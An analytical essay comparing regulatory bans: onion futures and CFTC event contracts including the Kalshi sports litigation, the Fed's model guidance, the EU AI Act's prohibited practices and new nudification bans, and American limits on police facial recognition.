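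Giving up models doesn't necessarily mean requiring more capital. Aiken and colleagues estimated that the new risk calculation would raise the largest banks' main capital requirement by 1.4 percent. But a lower surcharge on the most important banks and easier stress tests would more than offset this, cutting the requirement by 4.8 percent overall. A 2023 plan would have raised requirements by 20 percent (Reuters, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026). The banks welcomed the new proposal, then asked for less capital against trading. The proposal would also raise the threshold for the market-risk rules from $1 billion to $5 billion of trading activity (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026). The Fed's Board has scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026.

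### New guidance on models, and where AI fits

Banks use models for much more than capital, including detecting fraud, pricing loans and deciding who gets a credit card. In the United States, the main guidance on managing these models was a 2011 supervisory letter until the banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* describes the new letter, drawing on Kelly's experience as a regulator and bank executive.

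The letter defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It says banks should test a model across a range of conditions, keep monitoring it, and name the people responsible. The letter isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management makes the bank unsafe.

Normally a bank should finish testing a model before using it, but SR 26-2 allows exceptions for reasons such as "an urgent business need". If a fraud model stops working because criminals have changed their methods, using its replacement early would be better than waiting months for a full review. But JPMorgan's investment office could also have claimed an urgent need in January 2012, when it was over its limit and wanted a new model.

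Machine-learning systems that produce numerical estimates count as models under the letter. Generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, do not count unless they produce such estimates. A system that estimates an applicant's chance of default at 3 percent is covered, while a chatbot that summarises the application for a loan officer probably is not. The summary could affect the decision just as much, particularly if it leaves out the lost contract. The European Union's AI Act instead classifies AI by its use, and treats AI used to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

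Kelly expects separate rules for generative AI and agents, and thinks much of the existing practice would carry over, including testing before release and continuous monitoring. A bigger obstacle is that banks are responsible for these systems but buy many of them from companies that do not disclose their training data or algorithms. Kelly suggests a non-profit body that could inspect the systems under confidentiality agreements and certify them for every bank. German supervisors had access to the models they approved but still missed the errors, which came from how banks used the models after approval. A certifier would therefore need to keep collecting results from the banks and comparing them with the systems' predictions.

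## Two American bans in derivatives, on onion futures and on event contracts

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of something at a set price on a set future date. Farmers and food companies use futures to fix their prices early, and speculators use them to bet on price changes.

American law allows futures on almost any commodity, under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1958 Congress banned futures on onions. In 2010 it let the CFTC forbid contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity if the agency finds them contrary to the public interest. No American exchange has traded onion futures in more than sixty years, but exchanges that the CFTC oversees now take billions of dollars in trades on football games.

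### The onion corner of 1955

In the mid-1950s, onions made up about a fifth of trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. In the autumn of 1955, Vincent Kosuga, an onion farmer from New York State, and his partner Sam Siegel bought onions and onion futures until they controlled about 98 percent of the onions in Chicago. Traders call this a corner, because anyone who needs the goods has to deal with the people who hold them.

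Kosuga and Siegel then persuaded growers to buy some of the onions by threatening to dump the whole stock on the market. Meanwhile they sold futures, which would pay them if the price fell, and then dumped the onions anyway. A 50-pound bag that had cost $2.75 in August 1955 sold for 10 cents in March 1956, less than the price of the empty bag. Many growers went bankrupt.

Growers asked Congress to end trading in onion futures, and Gracie Pfost, a representative from Idaho, introduced a bill to ban it. E. B. Harris, the exchange's president, compared the bill to "burning down the barn to find a suitable rat". President Eisenhower signed it in August 1958, and the exchange sued and lost.

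The ban on onion futures is three sentences long, including the penalty. The U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024) forbids any contract for the sale of onions for future delivery on an exchange, with a fine of up to $5,000. Growers can still agree privately to sell next season's crop. Nobody has to judge a trader's purpose or prove harm, and the CFTC has no say. The small fine hardly matters, because an exchange has to advertise its contracts to attract traders and so could not run an onion market in secret.

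### Whether the ban made prices steadier

Farmers harvest most storage onions around the end of summer, and dealers keep them to sell through the winter. The price normally rises between harvest and spring, which pays dealers for storage and for the risk that the spring price will be lower than expected.

Suppose a dealer expects a bag of onions to sell for $1.60 in March, and storing it from October costs 30 cents. If the dealer wants another 30 cents for taking the risk, the most they will pay a grower in October is $1.00. A dealer who can sell March futures in October locks in the selling price and might accept 10 cents instead, which raises the offer to $1.20. The gap between the autumn and spring prices shrinks from 60 cents to 40. A futures market should therefore reduce the seasonal swing, even though speculators make up much of the trading.

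The Stanford economist Holbrook Working tested this in *Price Effects of Futures Trading* (1960). He found that onion prices rose less from harvest to spring in seasons when dealers used futures heavily than in seasons with little or no futures trading. His colleague Roger Gray added the first seasons after the ban in *Onions Revisited* (1963) and found that the seasonal swing had widened again to roughly its size before futures trading.

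A steady trend in farming would not explain why the price swing narrowed after the market opened and widened after it closed. But Gray had only a few seasons of data from after the ban, and one bad harvest can dominate a short average. Aaron Johnson, an economist who studied onion prices from 1930 to 1968 for the Department of Agriculture, found no significant effect in either direction. In *Populists versus theorists* (2007), David Jacks compared the prices of onions and several other commodities before and after futures markets opened or governments closed them. He found that prices were generally less volatile when futures existed, which supports Working and Gray.

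Recent onion prices are at least consistent with this. Fortune reported in 2008 that they had risen 400 percent between October 2006 and April 2007 and then fallen 96 percent by March 2008, all while onion futures were banned. Bad weather and then overproduction explain most of these swings, and a futures market would not have prevented either.

None of these studies tests the danger that worried Congress, which was that a futures market can steady prices in most years and still let two people ruin the growers in one. Banning the market prevents anyone from cornering it. But regulators deal with the same danger in wheat and corn by capping how many contracts a speculator may hold. Congress had put onion futures under federal supervision only in 1955, so regulators had little time to show whether they could control the market before Congress abolished it. The ban was probably a mistake, since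 growers could have been protected without abolishing the market, though onions are a small enough crop that the mistake has done little harm.

### A ban that depends on a finding

An event contract typically pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it trades at 60 cents, traders think the event has roughly a 60 percent chance.

The 2010 provision, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, bans a contract only if it involves one of the listed activities and the CFTC decides that the particular contract is contrary to the public interest. The CFTC "may determine" this, according to the text quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Unless the CFTC acts, an exchange can list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC that it complies with the law, and can normally start trading the next business day.

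In 2011 the CFTC tried to make the ban more automatic with Rule 40.11, which banned contracts in all five named categories. The law firm Cahill notes that the rule did not define the categories or specifically require the statute's public-interest analysis. Nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

The rule still worked for a while. According to a June 2026 CFTC notice in the Federal Register (2026), the agency blocked election contracts from an exchange called Nadex in 2012, and another exchange, ErisX, withdrew contracts on professional football games in 2021 before the agency had ruled on them.

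### The Kalshi election case

In 2023 Kalshi, a New York exchange for event contracts, proposed contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC rejected them that September. It reasoned that "gaming" includes betting on any contest, that many states ban betting on elections, and that the contracts could damage confidence in elections and were of little use to businesses.

Kalshi sued, and the federal district court in Washington ruled in its favor in September 2024. The court accepted Kalshi's view that gaming means playing games, or playing them for stakes, and that an election is not a game. It also held that a contract involves unlawful activity only if the event itself is unlawful. Otherwise, a contract on anything that a state bans betting on would count, and the category would cover almost everything. Because the contracts did not fall into any category, the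 court did not consider whether they were harmful.

An appeals court declined to suspend the ruling in October 2024, and Kalshi's customers traded on the next month's presidential election. The CFTC's new leadership dropped the appeal in May 2025. Kalshi had hired the president's eldest son as an adviser that January, but dropping the appeal also fitted the administration's general preference for lighter financial regulation.

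### From elections to football

Kalshi began offering contracts on sports in January 2025, and they soon made up most of its trading. This was awkward because Kalshi had just persuaded a judge that gaming means playing games. Opponents said so in a letter to the CFTC, reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book* (2026), and added that Congress had specifically meant to stop sports betting. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who drafted the provision, had told the Senate in 2010 that it would be easy to build a contract around the Super Bowl and that such contracts would be used only for gambling.

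Congress wrote the provision to keep sports betting off the exchanges, but by October 2025 Kalshi was telling an appeals court that it helped the company's case, as *Kalshi Says Rule About Prohibiting Gaming ‘Supports’ Sports Event Contract Legality* (O'Boyle, 2025) reported. Kalshi argued that Congress would not have given the CFTC power to review gaming contracts unless such contracts could be legal and belonged under the CFTC.

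The CFTC proposed a fuller definition of gaming in 2024 but withdrew it in February 2026, citing the lawsuits over who has authority (Federal Register notice, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets* puts trading in event contracts on CFTC-regulated exchanges at more than $25 billion in 2025.

The CFTC's new proposal of June 2026 would count sports as gaming but allow most sports contracts anyway, replacing the ban on them with managed permission. According to Front Office Sports (2026), contracts on final scores, players' statistics and whole seasons would stay legal. The proposal would rule out narrower bets, such as those on the next pitch in a baseball game, which the exchanges mostly didn't offer. The agency would treat elections as contests rather than gaming, and consider contracts on war, terrorism and assassination "highly likely"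 to be contrary to the public interest (Lofchie, *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*).

### The fight with the states in late 2026

The states have their own gambling laws, and Kalshi argues that federal law overrides them. Since 2010 the federal definition of a "swap" has included contracts that pay out on events with possible economic consequences, and the CFTC has exclusive authority over swaps on the exchanges it regulates. VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency took the position that sports event contracts are swaps but that a bet with a sportsbook is not.

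The difference between an event contract on a game and a sports bet is hard to see from the customer's side. Someone who buys 100 contracts at 60 cents pays $60 and gets $100 if the team wins. A sportsbook could offer the same $60 bet with the same payout. Kalshi matches customers with each other, whereas a sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet. States also tax and license sportsbooks and usually require their customers to be 21, while Kalshi accepts customers at 18.

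Kalshi won the first appeal in April 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled two to one that the contracts are swaps and that the state may not interfere with them. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* quotes the majority's reasoning, which depended on defining the case narrowly, as one about trading on federally licensed exchanges rather than sports gambling in general.

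Other courts have since sided with the states. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled 3–0 for Nevada, and the state's gaming regulator welcomed the decision, saying "This is sports betting" (Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Nevada* (2026)). In September the Sixth Circuit ruled 3–0 for Ohio and Tennessee, holding that the contracts are not swaps and that federal law would not protect them from state gambling law even if they were (Tupikova (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). In November the Fourth Circuit refused Kalshi an injunction against Maryland, though two of its judges gave different reasons (Tupikova (2026), in *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*).

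In the Nevada case, the court relied on Rule 40.11, the CFTC's old ban on gaming contracts, while the CFTC was arguing that the contracts at issue were legal. One of the judges, Kenneth Lee, wrote that the words "may determine" gave him pause, because they could mean that Congress had not excluded every gaming contract. He did not have to decide, since Rule 40.11 was still in force and "bars gaming contracts" (Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps*). The panel also reasoned that an exchange's own certification cannot override the rule, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The CFTC maintains that it has always had discretion over such contracts.

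Thirty-nine states and the National Football League asked the Supreme Court in October to hear New Jersey's case (Tupikova 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Later that month the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three petitions before the Court in early November and thought the justices would have to step in.

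### Why one ban held and the other gave way

| | Onion futures | Event contracts on gaming |
|---|---|---|
| What Congress named | One vegetable | A category, without a definition |
| What makes a contract illegal | Being an onion future on an exchange | A CFTC finding that it is against the public interest |
| What happens if the regulator does nothing | The ban stays | Trading goes ahead |
| Who can allow the trade | Congress | The CFTC |
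| Business at stake | About a fifth of one exchange's trading in 1955 | Most of a market that traded over $25 billion in 2025 |

All of these differences favour the onion ban, so we cannot tell from these two cases alone which mattered most. Films provide a partial test. In 2010 the CFTC approved futures on box-office takings, and the Hollywood studios objected. Congress then added "motion picture box office receipts" to the onion ban in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also created the event-contract provision. No exchange under the CFTC lists box-office futures today. Kalshi offers contracts on films' review scores instead, and the offshore platform of its rival Polymarket has taken bets on opening weekends. The ban on a named product has therefore lasted under the same regulator and against some of the same companies, although some betting has moved to review scores and offshore platforms, and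 film takings are a much smaller market than football.

Money seems to have mattered as well as wording. The event-contract provision was just as vague in 2012 and 2021, when Nadex and ErisX gave way. Kalshi had the money to sue, and by the time its disputes with the states reached the appeals courts, it also had a large business to defend and a federal agency on its side. The Chicago exchange also fought the onion ban, but after it lost, it found other products to trade, including pork bellies from 1961, and nobody was left with much to gain from lobbying for onion futures.

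The onion ban has lasted for reasons that have little to do with its merits. When Gray published his results in 1963, no official had the power to act on them. Congress reopened the section in 2010, decades after Working and Gray wrote, and extended the ban to film futures. The provision on event contracts at least allows the CFTC to treat an election differently from an assassination, and to change its mind when the evidence changes.

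## The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act falls between the onion ban, which names one product, and the event-contract provision, which leaves the decision to a regulator. It lists forbidden uses of AI, but most entries contain a qualifying word, such as "solely" or "untargeted", that regulators and courts will have to interpret. Eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two more, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on systems that make child abuse images, took effect on 2 December 2026.

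### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It forbids the practices in the top level because they pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights.

Below the prohibited practices are high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet certain conditions. These include software that helps choose job applicants, mark exams, assess creditworthiness or investigate crime, and AI that keeps products such as lifts safe. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep technical records and design it so that a person can oversee it. For chatbots and image generators, the Act usually requires only that people be told they are dealing with a machine or looking at generated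 material. It sets no rules for most other AI, such as spam filters.

The Act covers both the "provider", who develops and supplies a system, and the "deployer", who uses it at work. It also applies to foreign companies that supply AI systems in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, to research done before a product reaches the market, or to people using AI in their private lives.

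### The eight original bans

| Forbidden practice | Words that limit the ban | Example outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so that they make decisions they otherwise would not | Must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" | An advert that persuades openly |
| Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same | A large-print shopping assistant for older people |
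| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | The score must lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour | A bank's score based on missed loan payments |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | "Solely" on profiling or personality traits | Analysing evidence against an existing suspect |
| Building face databases from the internet or security cameras | "Untargeted" collection | Collecting pictures of one missing person |
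| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Except for medical or safety reasons | Inferring the emotions of a shop's customers |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Does not cover labelling lawfully acquired data | Checking whether a set of photos includes enough dark-skinned faces |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Unless strictly necessary for one of three purposes | Searching for a kidnapped child |

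The ban on live facial recognition covers only its use, so companies may still sell the equipment. For the other seven practices, the Act forbids both supplying the system and using it.

In the Commission's view, these practices violate fundamental rights by their nature, so testing could not make them acceptable. That reasoning fits the ban on social scoring. If a city refused a family housing because an AI system had counted their children's absences from school, a more accurate count would not make the refusal fair. The reasoning fits the ban on manipulation less well, because that ban applies only where significant harm is at least likely.

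The ban on scraping facial images overlaps with older data protection law. The Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for collecting people's photographs from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Companies could respond to the AI Act's ban in the same way.

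### Crime prediction and the word "solely"

Police forces can use software to estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime. The Act forbids this if the estimate depends "solely" on profiling the person or assessing their personality. Its preamble gives examples of the characteristics such an estimate might use, including nationality, number of children, debts and type of car.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that the Commission applies the ban only when three conditions are all met, which makes the threshold high. Somebody must supply or use the system, the system must assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, and the assessment must be based solely on profiling or personality.

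Suppose a police force wants to rank 10,000 residents by the chance that they will commit a burglary. The ban applies if the software uses only their age, address, debts and family circumstances. If a witness saw one resident climbing out of a burgled house, detectives may use software to help assess that suspicion. That system would be high-risk but lawful, because the suspicion is already based on a verifiable fact linked to a crime.

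Software that combines the residents' personal details with their past convictions is harder to classify. A conviction is a verifiable fact, but it concerns an old crime rather than the one the software predicts. The Commission says that any additional information must be real and substantial before the word "solely" stops applying. A police force therefore can't get round the ban by adding a token input, but there is still room to argue about how much the convictions must count.

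The force could also predict where burglaries may happen instead of who may commit them. Such forecasts are generally outside the ban because they do not assess a named person, according to a summary of the guidelines by the Italian law project BioDiritto. The Commission also excludes predictions about companies and about people's administrative offences. A force that may not score residents can therefore score their streets and send more patrols to the same homes. This is a mild form of displacement, since no resident is individually recorded as a likely burglar.

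### Emotions at work and at school

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The ban therefore does not cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of their emails. The preamble does not count fatigue as an emotion, so a haulage company may use a camera that detects when a driver is getting drowsy.

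Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace prevents a call centre from using voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry. The ban does not stop it from using the same software to track whether customers are angry, even on the same call.

In its guidelines, the Commission reads the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. A broad reading could have left a large gap, because an employer can describe almost any monitoring as concern for staff welfare. The exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or software that looks for burnout or depression at work. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use the exception to catch thieves among its staff. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

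The AI Act's preamble gives two reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education. The technology is unreliable, because people show the same feeling in different ways, and employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching. Legislators could have dealt with unreliability by requiring accuracy tests and allowing any system that passed. But workers who can't refuse to be monitored have grounds to object even if the system is accurate. The ban's scope mostly reflects this imbalance of power, since the Act allows the same software in shops.

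### Live facial recognition by police

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find someone suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery but not ordinary shoplifting, so police could not scan a high street for known shoplifters.

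A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass a law saying which of them it allows. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, they may start using the system and request permission within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

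Each use must also be reported to two national regulators, and the Commission must publish annual figures. Those figures should eventually show how often judges refuse authorisation, which is the best available test of whether the requirement limits use in practice.

The police have no exception to use unless their national parliament acts. The American provision on event contracts has the opposite default. American cities that have restricted police facial recognition have mostly done so through local bans.

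The word "live" is harder to apply. The Act counts recognition after a short delay as live, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute. But searching recorded footage the next day is classed as high-risk rather than prohibited. In March 2025, weeks after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, which could include Budapest's Pride march. Attending one was a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the Act permits live recognition. Civil rights groups and members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to intervene. Their argument depended on whether the police system was fast enough to count as live.

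### Why the high-risk rules are late

Several of the bans leave out practices that the high-risk tier is meant to cover, such as facial recognition on recorded footage and crime prediction that uses more than profiling. The EU planned to apply the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

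The regulation gives two reasons for the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need to comply, and many governments had been slow to set up their authorities. Allowing a use while managing its risks depends on both. A ban can take effect sooner because companies do not need a technical standard to know that a practice is prohibited.

Because the high-risk rules were delayed, a system just outside a ban faces none of them for 34 months, from February 2025 to December 2027, although data protection and discrimination law still apply to it. The original timetable left a gap of 18 months. Companies have more reason to keep a system just outside a ban when little regulation applies there.

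The EU also exempted systems already on the market when the rules begin in December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling identical units. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the rules begin and to avoid improving the product much afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a police force could use an unchanged crime-prediction system for more than two years before it has to comply.

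EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the delay extends the period without important safeguards. It did welcome legislators' decision to keep the duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights despite pressure to weaken it.

### Penalties and the authorities that impose them

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) compares this fine with the €15 million or 3 percent for failing to mark AI-generated material.

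To protect start-ups, the Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two figures. A website that undresses people in photographs and has an annual turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. In 2026 legislators extended this lower cap to slightly larger companies for lesser breaches, but not for prohibited practices.

The bans applied for six months before anyone could fine a company for breaking them, because the penalties took effect only in August 2025. Governments were also supposed to have named their enforcement authorities by then, and several were late:

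- Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telephone and energy networks, took on the job in the summer of 2026. It has more than 40 new posts for its work on the Act, according to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*.
- Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had a coordinating AI Office that was only five months old in December 2026, as NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported.
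- Austria had still not named an authority on 2 December 2026, according to a press release by the country's Green party, Grüne's *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026).

The 2026 regulation gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole charge of most systems whose supplier also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can demand documents, inspect offices, order access to a system and accept binding promises from a company. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a company, the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

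On the day the new bans took effect, the Commission imposed no fines but announced formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they were stopping the spread of undressing tools.

### The Grok images

Apps that remove the clothes from people in photographs first became popular in 2017, according to *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026). They caused scandals for years, but the scandal that led to the ban involved Grok, the much better-known chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In early 2026, users had Grok make huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children.

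X blamed users for the requests they had typed, according to *Sexualized images on X* by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated systems. The group had little confidence in existing enforcement. The Commission had fined X €120 million at the end of 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but for other breaches, including a failure to give researchers access to data.

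The need for a new EU ban was open to dispute. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said EU law already allowed the authorities to make X change the feature or switch it off. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendments, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law on such images.

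Both could be right, because they were talking about different targets. The Digital Services Act is strongest against the largest platforms, such as X. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. Existing law might have dealt with Grok but would have done little about a website that existed only to make fake nude images of people.

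### How the new bans treat general-purpose systems

One of the new bans covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child abuse material. A supplier can break either ban in two ways.

A supplier can break the ban by offering a system meant to make the forbidden material, or by offering a system with a wider purpose, such as a chatbot or an image generator, without proper safeguards. A system with a wider purpose falls under the ban only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes. The supplier complies if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent that outcome and it corrects misuse that it notices or that people report.

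The preamble lists possible safeguards, including removing such images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

For general-purpose systems, this entry on the list of bans works as a conditional permission, because a company can make its product lawful by taking more care. Even a tool built to make sexual images can be lawful if the people in them consent, but the supplier must distribute the tool in a way that lets the supplier reliably collect and prove that consent.

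The test for safeguards is a general standard with no numerical threshold. Suppose users of an image generator try two million times a month to digitally undress a real person. If the filters stop 99.9 percent of the attempts, users still get 2,000 images a month. A regulator could consider that reliable prevention or a serious failure.

The state of the art also depends on what the leading companies can do. Köver reports that OpenAI and Google block such requests but that people can get around the blocks. If every company's filters are weak, a weak filter may count as adequate. If one company finds a much better method, the others will have to improve, without a change in the law. The Fed's percentage limit on securities business never tightened in that way.

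Some of the other bans have precise limits. The ban on sexual images does not cover cartoons, virtual fitting rooms that reveal no intimate parts, or medical images made with the patient's consent. It allows people to brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, but not to use AI to make it more explicit. The exceptions to the ban on child abuse material include police work and tests of whether a system complies.

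A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material, so accidents do not count. Someone who acts purely in their private life is not a deployer, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate does not break the AI Act, though the teenager may well be committing a crime under national law. The bans target the supply of these tools and leave most of their users to be dealt with under criminal law.

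### Tools that stay online

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited undressing websites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the bans took effect. The ten sites had received 38 million visits worldwide in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. This is what one would expect if a ban works first on businesses that the authorities can easily reach.

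The sites' main precaution was to ask users to tick a box saying that they had consent. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a lifelike picture of a woman who doesn't exist, to avoid harming anyone. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight started making a nude version without payment, and six showed the result for free.

This is strong evidence that the sites had weak safeguards, but it does not prove that they broke the law. The ban protects only identifiable real people, so undressing an image of an invented person is legal. To prove a violation, a regulator would have to test a site with photographs of consenting real people or see how the site handles the pictures it receives. Mantzarlis recommends that the EU provide for one or the other. Regular reports under the Volcker Rule gave supervisors a similar view inside the banks, but these sites file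 no such reports.

Earlier efforts had moved the business around more than they had reduced it. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps made specifically for undressing people in Apple's and Google's app stores, which had apparently kept them out. But a Google search immediately brought up pages comparing and promoting undressing websites. Meta blocked searches for words such as "nudify" and sued one provider for advertising on its platforms, according to AlgorithmWatch, yet the problem remained widespread. In December 2026 Mantzarlis still found adverts on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

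Removing a site doesn't always remove its traces either. Shultz and colleagues, in an October 2026 study, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material. They found 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Fake sexual images of eight women were online at the time.

For 26 members, the search engine still listed pages from domains that had disappeared, some because the authorities had seized them. For 22, the researchers found "gateway" pages, which showed a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool. Gateway pages are hard to fit into a ban on AI systems because they do not generate anything themselves. Shultz and colleagues wanted the new rules to cover these pages. They also wanted search engines to drop every result for a seized domain, and proposed duties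 for app stores, payment companies and web hosts.

The duties on suppliers and hosts seem more promising than fines on the sites. According to Mantzarlis, the undressing sites depend on mainstream companies, including Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Such companies have European offices and far more to lose than €140,000. A site that loses its payment service can look for another, but there are fewer payment services than websites.

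### Objections to the bans

EDRi complained that legislators had rushed the new bans. They did move fast, since the Grok images appeared at the start of 2026 and the amendments were law by 8 July. But the text is in some ways more careful than the older bans, because it separates suppliers from users and specifies which images count. The haste shows more in the problems around the ban, such as missing authorities, the lack of a way to test websites, and the gateway pages. More months of drafting might have helped with those problems, but would also have delayed the ban.

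Another objection is that the exceptions are broad enough to defeat the rules. How much this matters depends on who controls the exception. Police who want to use live facial recognition need a parliament to pass a law and a judge to approve the use, so they cannot widen the exception themselves. The ban on crime prediction is weaker because the software's designers choose its inputs. They can add information until the prediction no longer depends "solely" on profiling, and nobody has to approve this in advance. The limits on emotion recognition fall in between. An employer has to persuade a regulator that its reason is medical or about safety, but only if somebody complains or the regulator investigates.

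Critics also worry about lost innovation. Anyone can download and alter an open-source model, and Köver reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that holding developers liable for every misuse would harm open research and let a few large companies dominate the market even more. The legislators accepted much of this argument. Developers may still build the ability to generate such images, and someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. But that person may be anonymous and outside Europe. At least two of the undressing sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

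The ban on using AI to undress strangers probably prevents little useful innovation. The ban on emotion recognition in education could prevent more. A tutoring program that noticed from a pupil's face that they were frustrated could slow down or offer an easier question, but the ban rules this out even if the pupil and the parents would welcome it. The ban still allows a program to get some of the same information from wrong answers and long pauses. It is an open question whether reading the pupil's face would add much, and schools in the EU are unlikely to find out.

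## American bans on police facial recognition

The EU's rule on live facial recognition covers the police of nearly every member state. The United States has no national rule like it, so cities and states have written their own. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the technology. Police in neighboring towns can usually still use it.

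Police use facial recognition in two ways. In a photo search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the faces in a database of arrest photos or driving licences, and returns the closest matches for someone to check. In live recognition, cameras scan the faces of everyone who walks past, and software alerts an officer if a face is similar enough to one on a watchlist of wanted people.

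Photo searches and live scanning put different innocent people at risk. If f is the chance that the software wrongly matches two strangers, searching for one photo in a database of N people produces about N × f false matches, and scanning P people against a watchlist of W produces about P × W × f. When f is 1 in 10 million, a search of 20 million driving licences returns on average two innocent people, who may live far from the crime. A camera that scans 100,000 people against a watchlist of 1,000 gives about ten false alerts, all for people who happened to walk past. A stricter setting lowers f, but the software then misses more of the people the police want.

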